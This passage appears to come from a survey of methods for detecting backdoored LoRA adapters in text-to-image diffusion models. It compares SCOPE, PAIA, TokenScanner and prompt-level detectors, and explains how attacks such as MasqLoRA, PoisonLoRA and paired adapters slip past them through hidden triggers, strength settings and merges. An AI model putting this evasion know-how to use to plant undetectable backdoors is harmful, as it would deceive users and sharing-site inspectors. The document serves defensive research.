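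The benchmark contained 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The researchers downloaded 48 and trained the other 116 themselves, on 19 public figures and ten invented people. The main comparison used a smaller set for Stable Diffusion 1.5, apparently 51 adapters, all with readable triggers such as the person's name:

| Method | How it looks for the concept | Mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
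| DPO-Diff-EPO | Optimises prompts until pictures with and without the adapter differ strongly | 0.509 |
| CompCon | Finds visual differences, then prompts that bring them out | 0.475 |
| DriftScope | Ranks tokens by how far the adapter shifts what they produce | 0.435 |
| VisDiff | Describes how pictures with the adapter differ from those without | 0.383 |
| PEZ | Fits a prompt to images of the target | 0.183 |
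| SCOPE | Searches the weights, then renders a shortlist | 0.114 |

PEZ had access to the target but still came second. The other four methods, like SCOPE, had no information about the concept. Unlike SCOPE, CompCon and DPO-Diff-EPO generate images throughout their searches.

The SCOPE paper adapted the four low-ranked methods from other tasks. They look for any change the adapter made, which may be incidental. For example, an adapter trained on photographs of one actor might also alter the lighting of every portrait, and the search could find the lighting change instead of the actor.

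An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time, shows how badly the four other methods did. When SCOPE drew its candidates at random from the word lists instead of searching the weights, the discrepancy was 0.393. VisDiff, the best of the four, did hardly any better.

The method's results depend mostly on the search through the weights. Replacing the two strongest input directions with random ones raised the discrepancy to 0.334, and using the two weakest raised it to 0.398. Using only the strongest direction (0.128) or the top four (0.127) made little difference.

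Without the rendering stage, the discrepancy was still only 0.130. With rendering but no agreement term, it was 0.208, which is worse than without rendering. The distance term alone evidently favors strange pictures like the spiral, and the agreement term keeps them from being selected.

Art styles were harder to recover than people, with a discrepancy of 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL, not far below the limit of 0.3. This is unsurprising, since two watercolours of different subjects have less in common than two portraits of the same person.

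#### When the trigger means nothing

A word search can easily assemble a name from strings such as "brad" and "pitt". To see how much this helped, the researchers trained two adapters for each of their 29 people on each base model, with identical images and settings. One adapter's captions used the person's name, and the other's used a meaningless string of letters and digits. The average discrepancy rose from 0.129 with names to 0.252 with meaningless strings.

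They conclude that SCOPE still works, since 0.252 is below 0.3. The breakdown is less reassuring:

| People and base model | Name as trigger | Meaningless trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Invented people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| Public figures, SDXL | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| Invented people, SDXL | 0.212 | 0.358 |

For invented people, the average on SDXL is above the 0.3 limit. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the average is 0.292, just within the limit, but this is barely an improvement on the 0.313 that the random-word version of SCOPE scored for the same group. Any portrait is probably fairly similar to an invented face by CLIP's measure, so 0.3 is too generous for this group. The result for public figures is much more convincing, because random words scored 0.472 there.

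The meaningless triggers were difficult partly because SCOPE joins only alphabetic fragments, so it could seldom spell them and had to rely on related words. It also discards non-ASCII characters, including Rickrolling's look-alike letters and emojis. Neighbouring tokens might still reveal such a trigger, as they often do for TokenScanner.

The researchers also trained 29 adapters with a penalty that spreads the weight change more evenly over its directions. Twenty-five of these could still draw the concept, and SCOPE missed it in one of them (4.0%).

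### Checking for a concept named in advance

A site sometimes has a specific concept to look for, such as a film character whose owner has complained. Yuan and colleagues built PAIA for this case. The inspector supplies about ten images of the concept, and PAIA tests whether the adapter has learned it, without needing a trigger or generating any images.

PAIA adds noise $\epsilon$ to each image, as in training, and has the model predict that noise with and without the adapter. The calibrated error is the difference between the two squared errors:

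$$\mathcal{L}^t=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\epsilon_{W'}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2-\|\epsilon_{W}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2\Big]$$

Here $W'$ are the weights with the adapter, $W$ those of the base model, and $c$ is the embedding of an automatic caption. If the base model's error on pictures of Pikachu is 0.10 and the adapted model's is 0.07, the result, −0.03, suggests that the adapter learned Pikachu. An unrelated character might give a value near zero, or a positive one if the adapter has made the model worse at drawing it.

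The caption is a weak point because it will not contain the right trigger. In the later half of denoising, when the prompt has little effect, Yuan and colleagues compare the models unchanged. The calibrated error separates concepts best in the earlier half, but the prompt also matters most then, so they switch off the adapter's changes to the cross-attention layers and keep its other changes.

PAIA decides using an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags a data point as unusual if a few random cuts can separate it from the others. It fits the forest to the errors on 100 or more images of things the adapter should not have learned. If the errors on images of the concept are unusual by comparison, PAIA concludes that the adapter has learned the concept.

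On adapters that Yuan and colleagues trained, PAIA was 92% accurate for both celebrities and cartoon characters. The best alternative that used an optimised prompt combined PEZ with rendering and an image classifier, and it reached 75% and 77% respectively. On 690 adapters from Civitai, PAIA was 93% to 97% accurate, depending on the category. The precision and TPR imply an FPR of 3% to 8%. Many of the errors involved closely related subjects, such as two characters from the same film.

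The SCOPE paper compared SCOPE with PAIA using two yes-or-no questions about each adapter, one about its real concept and one about a different concept. SCOPE was correct 98.0% of the time and PAIA 95.1%, a gap of only three answers in what were apparently 102. The paper also used its own version of PAIA because no public code existed, so the difference is too small to mean much.

Running time is a bigger practical difference. PAIA took about eight minutes for the first concept it checked in an adapter and 54 seconds for each further one. At that rate, the site would need about 15 hours to check each adapter for 1,000 protected people and characters.

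### The advertised concept and the hidden one

SCOPE looks for the "dominant hidden concept", the main thing that the uploader trained the adapter to draw. In a backdoored adapter, that may be the advertised character. Liu and Zhang assume in their threat model that a backdoored adapter can keep its normal function. With MasqLoRA's adapter, a search for the dominant concept could return an ordinary car instead of the hidden cat.

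Whether this happens depends on whether the activation word or the trigger produces the stronger signal. Suppose the activation word is in 80 training captions and the trigger in 20. By the argument behind TokenScanner, the activation word receives four times as many gradients. Each triggered caption might still have a larger effect, since the base model must change more to draw a cat when asked for a car than to draw a particular car. TokenScanner's rankings show that a backdoor can produce the strongest signal, but it is an open question how often it would in an adapter trained mostly on an advertised character.

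Parts of SCOPE's design make it harder to find a weaker, secondary concept. If the activation word lies along $v_1$ and the trigger along $v_2$, the product in the alignment score is close to zero for each alone. The score is highest for embeddings that lie partly along both directions. A trigger along some third direction does not count toward the score.

The agreement term causes a similar problem during rendering. The spiral in the invented example could be a generation failure or an attacker's target. A hidden target should look different from the advertised character, and probably only a few of the shortlisted prompts would produce it. The agreement term is therefore the rule most likely to reject a backdoor, even though it improves SCOPE's results more than any other rule in the rendering stage.

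No published test shows whether a search can find a hidden concept in an adapter that also has an advertised one. Each adapter that the SCOPE researchers trained contains one person, and none of their tests used an adapter with both kinds of concept. They acknowledge that adapters with several comparably strong concepts may need repeated or broader searches. Tests of other methods that read the weights have the same gap, since the roughly 4,730 adapters that Africa and colleagues trained also had one concept each.

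An easy change would be to show a reviewer the outliers as well as the winning prompt. SCOPE has already rendered them, and a reviewer could look through 48 prompts with five pictures each in a few minutes. This would help only if the search had put the trigger on the shortlist. Another option is to subtract the strongest directions from $\Delta W$ and search again, although each round would also bring up more of the incidental changes that led the other methods to wrong results.

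PAIA depends less on dominance. Yuan and colleagues trained adapters on one, two and three concepts, and accuracy hardly changed except for a slight drop with two celebrities. PAIA was also 94% accurate for celebrities and 92% accurate for cartoon characters when the trigger had nothing to do with the concept, as in a simple backdoor. But in this setting too, the adapter had learned only the concept, and the inspector already knew what to look for.

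PAIA would have more difficulty detecting backdoors that redirect the prompt to something ordinary. The base model can already draw cats well, so an adapter that draws a cat for "cool car" won't necessarily predict noise in cat pictures any better than the base model does. PoisonLoRA's task injection edits only the keys and values, and PAIA switches those changes off in the earlier half of denoising, so it would get no signal there. Yuan and colleagues describe their method as non-adversarial and leave uploaders who try to evade it to future work.

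The SCOPE paper warns that failing to find a prompt is not evidence that an adapter is benign. A successful search on a backdoored adapter could be more misleading, because a reviewer who sees the advertised character in SCOPE's pictures would have good reason to think the adapter's page is accurate, but would learn nothing about the trigger.

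## How reliable and how costly the tests are on style and character adapters

The activation word of a character adapter makes the character appear almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Many backdoor tests search for words with this kind of effect. Adapters are therefore harder to judge than full models, because even a benign adapter is supposed to contain such a word.

### Telling a trigger from an activation word

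A backdoor usually differs from an activation word in three ways. The maker conceals the trigger, the target has little to do with what the adapter advertises, and the adapter produces the target as a second response, in addition to the advertised one. None of these is decisive alone:

| Adapter | Word disclosed? | Content fits the page? | Second response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character adapter that lists its activation word | Yes | Yes | No |
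| Character adapter that lists no word | No | Yes | No |
| Character adapter with a word for each outfit | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| MasqLoRA car adapter that draws a cat for "cool car" | No | No | Yes |
| PoisonLoRA style adapter that adds a brand's logo to sportswear | No | Partly | Yes |

Disclosure is the easiest to check, since a site can compare the words a scan returns with those on the adapter's page. However, Yuan and colleagues found that most adapters on Civitai list no activation word, so a site that treated every undisclosed word as a trigger would flag much of its catalogue.

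To check whether the content fits the page, an inspector usually has to generate images with the candidate word. A cat from a car adapter would stand out, but a logo on a sports shirt would not. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could dismiss the logo as an accident of image generation.

A second response is probably the most informative sign, but it is hard to measure from the weights. TokenScanner's ratio measures how much of the response a few tokens receive, not how many different things those tokens produce, so one activation word and one trigger could give the same ratio. An inspector could group the top tokens by their embeddings, render a few pictures for each group and check whether the pictures show different things from group to group. None of the detectors described so far does this automatically.

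Lyu and colleagues suggest a probe that looks for a second response close to the advertised one. It takes the adapter's subject, such as "car", and the same subject with an everyday word in front, such as "cool car". It then measures how similar the two are in the base model and in the adapted model:

$$d = \cos_{\text{base}}(\text{car},\,\text{cool car}) - \cos_{\text{adapted}}(\text{car},\,\text{cool car})$$

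A benign adapter should change "car" and "cool car" in about the same way, which keeps $d$ small. With MasqLoRA, the similarity dropped sharply at the word "cool" in both the text encoder and the denoising network, while a benign adapter stayed close to the base model.

The probe needs no images, so it could test a thousand everyday words quickly. But Lyu and colleagues demonstrated it on only one trigger, without measuring its true or false positive rate. The inspector also has to know the adapter's subject, and a list of everyday words would miss a secret key such as "pass=9071".

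### How activation words raise the threshold

The input-level version of TokenScanner provides the clearest measurement of the problem. It assigns each prompt the score of its highest-scoring token. For each suspect model, Liu and Zhang set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of 1,000 clean photo captions. For adapters, they added the activation word to the clean captions, both when setting the threshold and when testing.

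Suppose, for example, that ordinary captions score up to 2, captions with the activation word score between 5 and 7, and triggered prompts score between 6 and 10. A threshold of 2 would catch every triggered prompt, but it would also flag everyone who used the activation word as intended. A threshold just below 7 would flag only a few of those users, but it would miss the weaker triggered prompts.

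On MasqLoRA, the detector caught 69.0% of triggered prompts for object adapters and 75.6% for style adapters, with a false positive rate of about 5%. Liu and Zhang attribute the low detection rates mainly to the activation words. The AUCs were 94.8% and 96.4%, so triggered prompts tended to score higher than clean ones, but the two groups overlapped near the threshold.

On PoisonLoRA, the same detector caught every triggered prompt with a false positive rate of 1% or less, even though the clean captions also contained activation words. The PoisonLoRA triggers must have produced much stronger responses than the activation words. How much activation words hurt detection therefore depends on the attack.

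### Prompt-level detectors that receive the true trigger

Liu and Zhang compared prompt-level detectors on adapter attacks in two tests. In the first, they ran one prompt through each of 840 backdoored and 840 harmless public adapters. The prompt for each backdoored adapter contained the true trigger, which a real inspector would not have. The rival detectors were NaviT2I, which masks one word at a time, and GrainPS, which looks for anomalies in cross-attention. In the second test, they used 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts for each backdoored model.

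The table gives the TPR, in percent, for the four attacks designed for adapters. For the single-prompt test, the FPR is the share of all 840 harmless adapters that the detector flagged. For the 500-prompt test, the FPR is given as a range across the four attacks.

| Detector | Test | MasqLoRA, object | MasqLoRA, style | PoisonLoRA, concept hijacking | PoisonLoRA, task injection | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
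| GrainPS | Single prompt | 94.2 | 85.8 | 3.3 | 28.3 | 18.5 |
| NaviT2I | Single prompt | 96.7 | 100 | 1.7 | 41.7 | 26.1 |
| GrainPS | 500 prompts | 12.4 | 89.0 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 12–18 |
| NaviT2I | 500 prompts | 52.4 | 94.6 | 4.2 | 47.0 | 8–12 |
| SET | 500 prompts | 17.8 | 23.6 | 33.6 | 21.6 | 6–10 |
| DAA-S | 500 prompts | 5.8 | 10.6 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 3–6 |
| TokenScanner, input-level | 500 prompts | 69.0 | 75.6 | 100 | 100 | 1–5 |

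In the single-prompt test, NaviT2I flagged 116 of 120 MasqLoRA object adapters (96.67%) but 2 of 120 concept-hijacking adapters (1.67%). GrainPS flagged 113 of the object adapters (94.17%) and 4 of the concept-hijacking adapters (3.33%). Both detectors flagged harmless adapters far more often than hijacked ones, so a flag from either would have been evidence against hijacking.

A likely reason is that concept hijacking uses ordinary keywords and changes only part of the picture. Masking the word "sportswear" changes the clothes in a clean model too, so the trigger does not stand out from the other words. MasqLoRA's trigger "cool" replaces the whole subject, and masking it brings back the car.

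The two tests gave very different results in places, although the same researchers ran both. GrainPS caught 94% of MasqLoRA object adapters in the single-prompt test but only 12% of triggered prompts in the 500-prompt test. Activation words in the clean captions may have raised its threshold, but its TPR on style adapters hardly changed between the tests. The 500-prompt results may also reflect quirks of a few adapters, whereas the single-prompt test covered 120 adapters for each attack.

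DAA-S did little better than flagging prompts at random. Its inventors used triggered prompts to help choose its settings, while Liu and Zhang set every detector's threshold using only clean prompts. The AUC of DAA-S was also poor, at 30% to 61% on these four attacks.

Another group reports much better results on MasqLoRA. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, present NDDL, a detector that learns how normal generation proceeds. At each denoising step, it summarises the attention maps, the partly denoised image and the predicted noise as a list of numbers $r_t$. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next list $\hat r_{t+1}$. The detector then measures the prediction error, where $d$ is the length of the list:

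$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\,\|r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\|_2^2$$

NDDL averages the error over short windows of steps and flags the prompt if any window's average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold from clean prompts, as NaviT2I does.

The researchers tested five detectors on an adapter with the trigger "cool car", using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts. NDDL classified 98.2% of the prompts correctly. STEDF, which looks for anomalies in the weights and across denoising steps, reached 97.5%, NaviT2I 91.3%, T2IShield 81.3% and UFID 68.1%. In Liu and Zhang's 500-prompt test on MasqLoRA object adapters, NaviT2I's TPR and FPR imply an accuracy of only about 71%.

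The tests by Li, Liu and colleagues were probably easier. They took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a large collection of real users' prompts, few of which mention cars. If all the triggered prompts mentioned a car and most of the clean ones did not, a detector could have responded partly to the cars. Results on another attack, EvilEdit, also suggest that their tests were easier. T2IShield had an AUC of 85.8% on it in their tests, compared with 45% to 65% in four other groups' tests.

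NDDL can also identify the trigger in a flagged prompt. It replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning and checks how far the score falls. On MasqLoRA, it found every trigger token in 98.5% of cases, compared with 96.8% for NaviT2I and 81.3% for T2IShield.

### A classifier trained on poisoned adapters

Chen and colleagues, who created PoisonLoRA, did not test it with prompt-level detectors. They set aside DAA and GrainPS because these assume unrealistic knowledge of the attack. They also excluded T2IShield as suitable only for pixel-level diffusion, but this is mistaken because T2IShield uses the cross-attention maps of text-to-image models.

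Instead, they used PEFTGuard, a classifier that detects poisoned adapters directly from their weights. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 100 adapters whose targets matched the training examples and 100 with new targets. Half of each test set was poisoned. The best versions correctly classified 84% of the adapters with familiar targets and 78% of those with new ones.

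Chen and colleagues conclude that PEFTGuard generalises poorly, but their figures do not support their further conclusion that an attacker could probably evade it by choosing a new target. All versions that used the key or value weights caught every poisoned adapter in both tests, so their only errors were false alarms. With a TPR of 100%, an accuracy of 84% means an FPR of 32%, and an accuracy of 78% means an FPR of 44%. The version that used keys and values together had an FPR of 76% on the test with new targets.

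PEFTGuard would be useless to a sharing site for a different reason. It would wrongly flag a third or more of harmless uploads. A version that used only the query weights flagged nothing, presumably because the prompt acts through the keys and values.

### The share of flags that would be correct

When backdoors are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even for a good detector. If $p$ is the share of adapters with a backdoor, the share of flags that are correct is

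$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

TokenScanner's default threshold had a TPR of 96.55% and an FPR of 10.95%. Liu and Zhang also tried a stricter one, the 95th percentile of the reference adapters, which reduced the FPR to 5.24% and the TPR to 84.29%. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 uploads if those rates held:

| Backdoored adapters | Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct flags |
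|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Default | 97 | 3 | 1,084 | 8.2% |
| 1 in 100 | Stricter | 84 | 16 | 519 | 14.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Default | 9.7 | 0.3 | 1,094 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Stricter | 8.4 | 1.6 | 523 | 1.6% |

The stricter threshold halves the false alarms, but the great majority of flags are still wrong. If one adapter in 100 is backdoored, the stricter threshold misses about 12 more backdoors and saves the site from checking 565 harmless adapters. For half of the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 1% without lowering the TPR.

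The reference set is too small to set such a threshold reliably. Liu and Zhang used 200 benign reference adapters and compared each suspect only with references that change the same parts of the model. Some of these groups are small. Few public adapters change only the text encoder, so they trained 60 of their own for that group. Six of 60 adapters lie above the 90th percentile, but none lies above the 99th. A site would need thousands of references to estimate an FPR of 1% with any confidence.

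Given these figures, the tests shouldn't be used to ban adapters automatically, but they could serve as a first pass before a closer look. An inspector could take the top five tokens of each flagged adapter and render each token in two prompts, one with the activation word and one without. At four images per prompt, this makes 40 images per adapter, or 80 seconds at two seconds each. For the 1,181 flags in the table's first row, rendering would take about 26 hours on one card, and review would take about 20 hours at one minute per adapter.

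Inspectors need to test prompts both with and without the activation word, because that word can strengthen or weaken a trigger. In one of Chen and colleagues' hijacked style adapters, the keyword alone produced the target in 10.8% of images, while the keyword with the activation word produced it in 97.8%. In one task-injection adapter, the secret key alone worked in 98.0% of images, but with the activation word it worked in 28.4%. An inspector who used only one kind of prompt might clear a backdoored adapter that the scan had correctly flagged.

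Prompt-level detectors raise even more false alarms for each attack they catch, because triggered prompts are likely to be even rarer than backdoored adapters. Suppose a service hosts a MasqLoRA object adapter, and 10 of 100,000 prompts for it contain the trigger. The input-level version of TokenScanner would catch seven of them and refuse about 5,200 harmless prompts.

### Time, images and reference data

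The next table covers tests that examine one prompt. Different groups measured the times on different graphics cards, so small differences mean little. "Extra images" excludes the image the user requested.

| Test | Extra images | Access needed | Reference data | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 4 | Finished images | 20 clean prompts | 24 s on two RTX 3090s |
| BlackMirror | 5 | Finished images | None | 25.5 s on two RTX 3090s |
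| T2IShield | 0 | Attention maps | Fixed threshold or trained classifier | 3.2 s on an RTX 4090, including the user's picture |
| NaviT2I | 0 | Activations | Clean prompts | 1.24 s on an RTX 3090 |
| DAA-S | 0 | Attention maps | Clean and triggered prompts | 0.41 s on an RTX 4090 |
| SET | 0 | Attention layers | 1,000 clean prompts | About 30 network passes |
| TNC-Detect | 0 | Log of noise predictions | 500 clean prompts | Almost none |
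| NDDL | 0 | Attention, image and noise at each step | Clean prompts | Much of one generation run |
| TokenScanner, input-level | 0 | Weights and clean base model | 1,000 clean prompts | 0.0009 s on an RTX 4090 |

Tests of a whole adapter or text encoder run once per upload instead of once per prompt:

| Test | Images rendered | Access needed | Reference data | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
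| Rendering every token | About 198,000 | Finished images | None | About 110 hours (estimate) |
| SCOPE | Up to 480 | Weights and base model | None | Up to 16 minutes (estimate), plus the search |
| PAIA | 0 | Weights and base model | About 10 images of the concept and 100 of other things | 8 minutes, then 54 s for each further concept |
| AMDET | 0 | Text encoder and a clean version | 4,000 clean prompts | 5.6 minutes |
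| TokenScanner | 0 | Weights and base model | 200 benign adapters | 0.4–3.4 s |

TokenScanner's times leave out loading the model and computing the base model's embeddings. At 3.4 seconds each, scanning 10,000 adapters would take 9.4 hours on one GPU. Checking the flagged adapters would therefore take longer than the scan.

A test that runs on every prompt soon takes more computing time than a single scan. The slowest TokenScanner scan takes about as long as checking three prompts with NaviT2I. Checking a million prompts would take about 340 hours of computing time with NaviT2I and about 6,700 hours on a pair of cards with UFID. But a customer who can access only the finished images must use a black-box test such as UFID or BlackMirror.

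Rendering candidate triggers can also create legal risk, because an inspector does not know in advance what the adapter will draw. If it draws child sexual abuse material, generating the image may be a crime, even for testing. Africa and colleagues' classifier avoids this problem because it uses only the weights. But a site that suspects such material cannot render images to identify false alarms, so a low FPR matters even more.

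### What a test of one adapter alone can miss

An inspector normally tests one adapter at one strength on one base model, but users change all three. Chen and colleagues found that in three of their four attack scenarios, PoisonLoRA's success rate rose from almost zero at a strength of 0.5 to more than 90% at 1.0. Pictures made at half strength would therefore look clean. A site should render at full strength as well as at the strength the adapter's page recommends. TokenScanner's ratio is the same at any strength.

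The choice of base model mattered less for the backdoor itself. Chen and colleagues made their poisoned adapters for DreamShaper, a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and loaded them on three other community models. Success rates stayed between 94% and 100%, so an inspector who knew the trigger could have confirmed the backdoor on any of the four.

However, the base model and sampler did affect how often the backdoor activated without its keyword. One poisoned adapter added a brand's logo to 7% of images on DreamShaper but to none on the other three models. Across five samplers, the rate ranged from 8% to 24%. A reviewer who tried only ordinary prompts might miss the logo, depending on the settings.

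Merged adapters are harder to test because a merged file can contain several activation words. Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned style adapter with a clean one, giving the clean one 1.5 times the weight. The keyword alone then produced the target in 29.4% of images, and adding both adapters' activation words to the prompt raised the rate to 72.8%. An inspector who does not know those activation words would therefore test the file under conditions that make the backdoor less likely to appear. The SCOPE paper says its results do not establish how well its method works on merged adapters.

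Testing one adapter at a time can miss behaviour that depends on loading two together. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of adapters that each work as advertised alone but redirect the picture to a target when a user loads both. The matched pairs produced the target in about 98% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, compared with only 3% to 5% for single adapters. No word in the prompt triggers the redirection, so searching the vocabulary for a trigger would find nothing.

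Testing a matched pair is easy, since ordinary prompts should reveal the change, but 10,000 adapters form about 50 million pairs. Rendering four images for each pair would take nearly 13 years on one GPU. A site could test only the pairs that users often load together or that uploaders recommend, but it would miss rare matched pairs.

A prompt-level detector may not help a user who loads such a pair. NaviT2I, SET and NDDL learn what is normal from clean prompts run through the loaded model. With both adapters active, those prompts would also produce the redirected pictures, and the detector would classify the results as normal. The user would need to calibrate the detector with one adapter at a time, or compare the pictures from each adapter with those from the pair.
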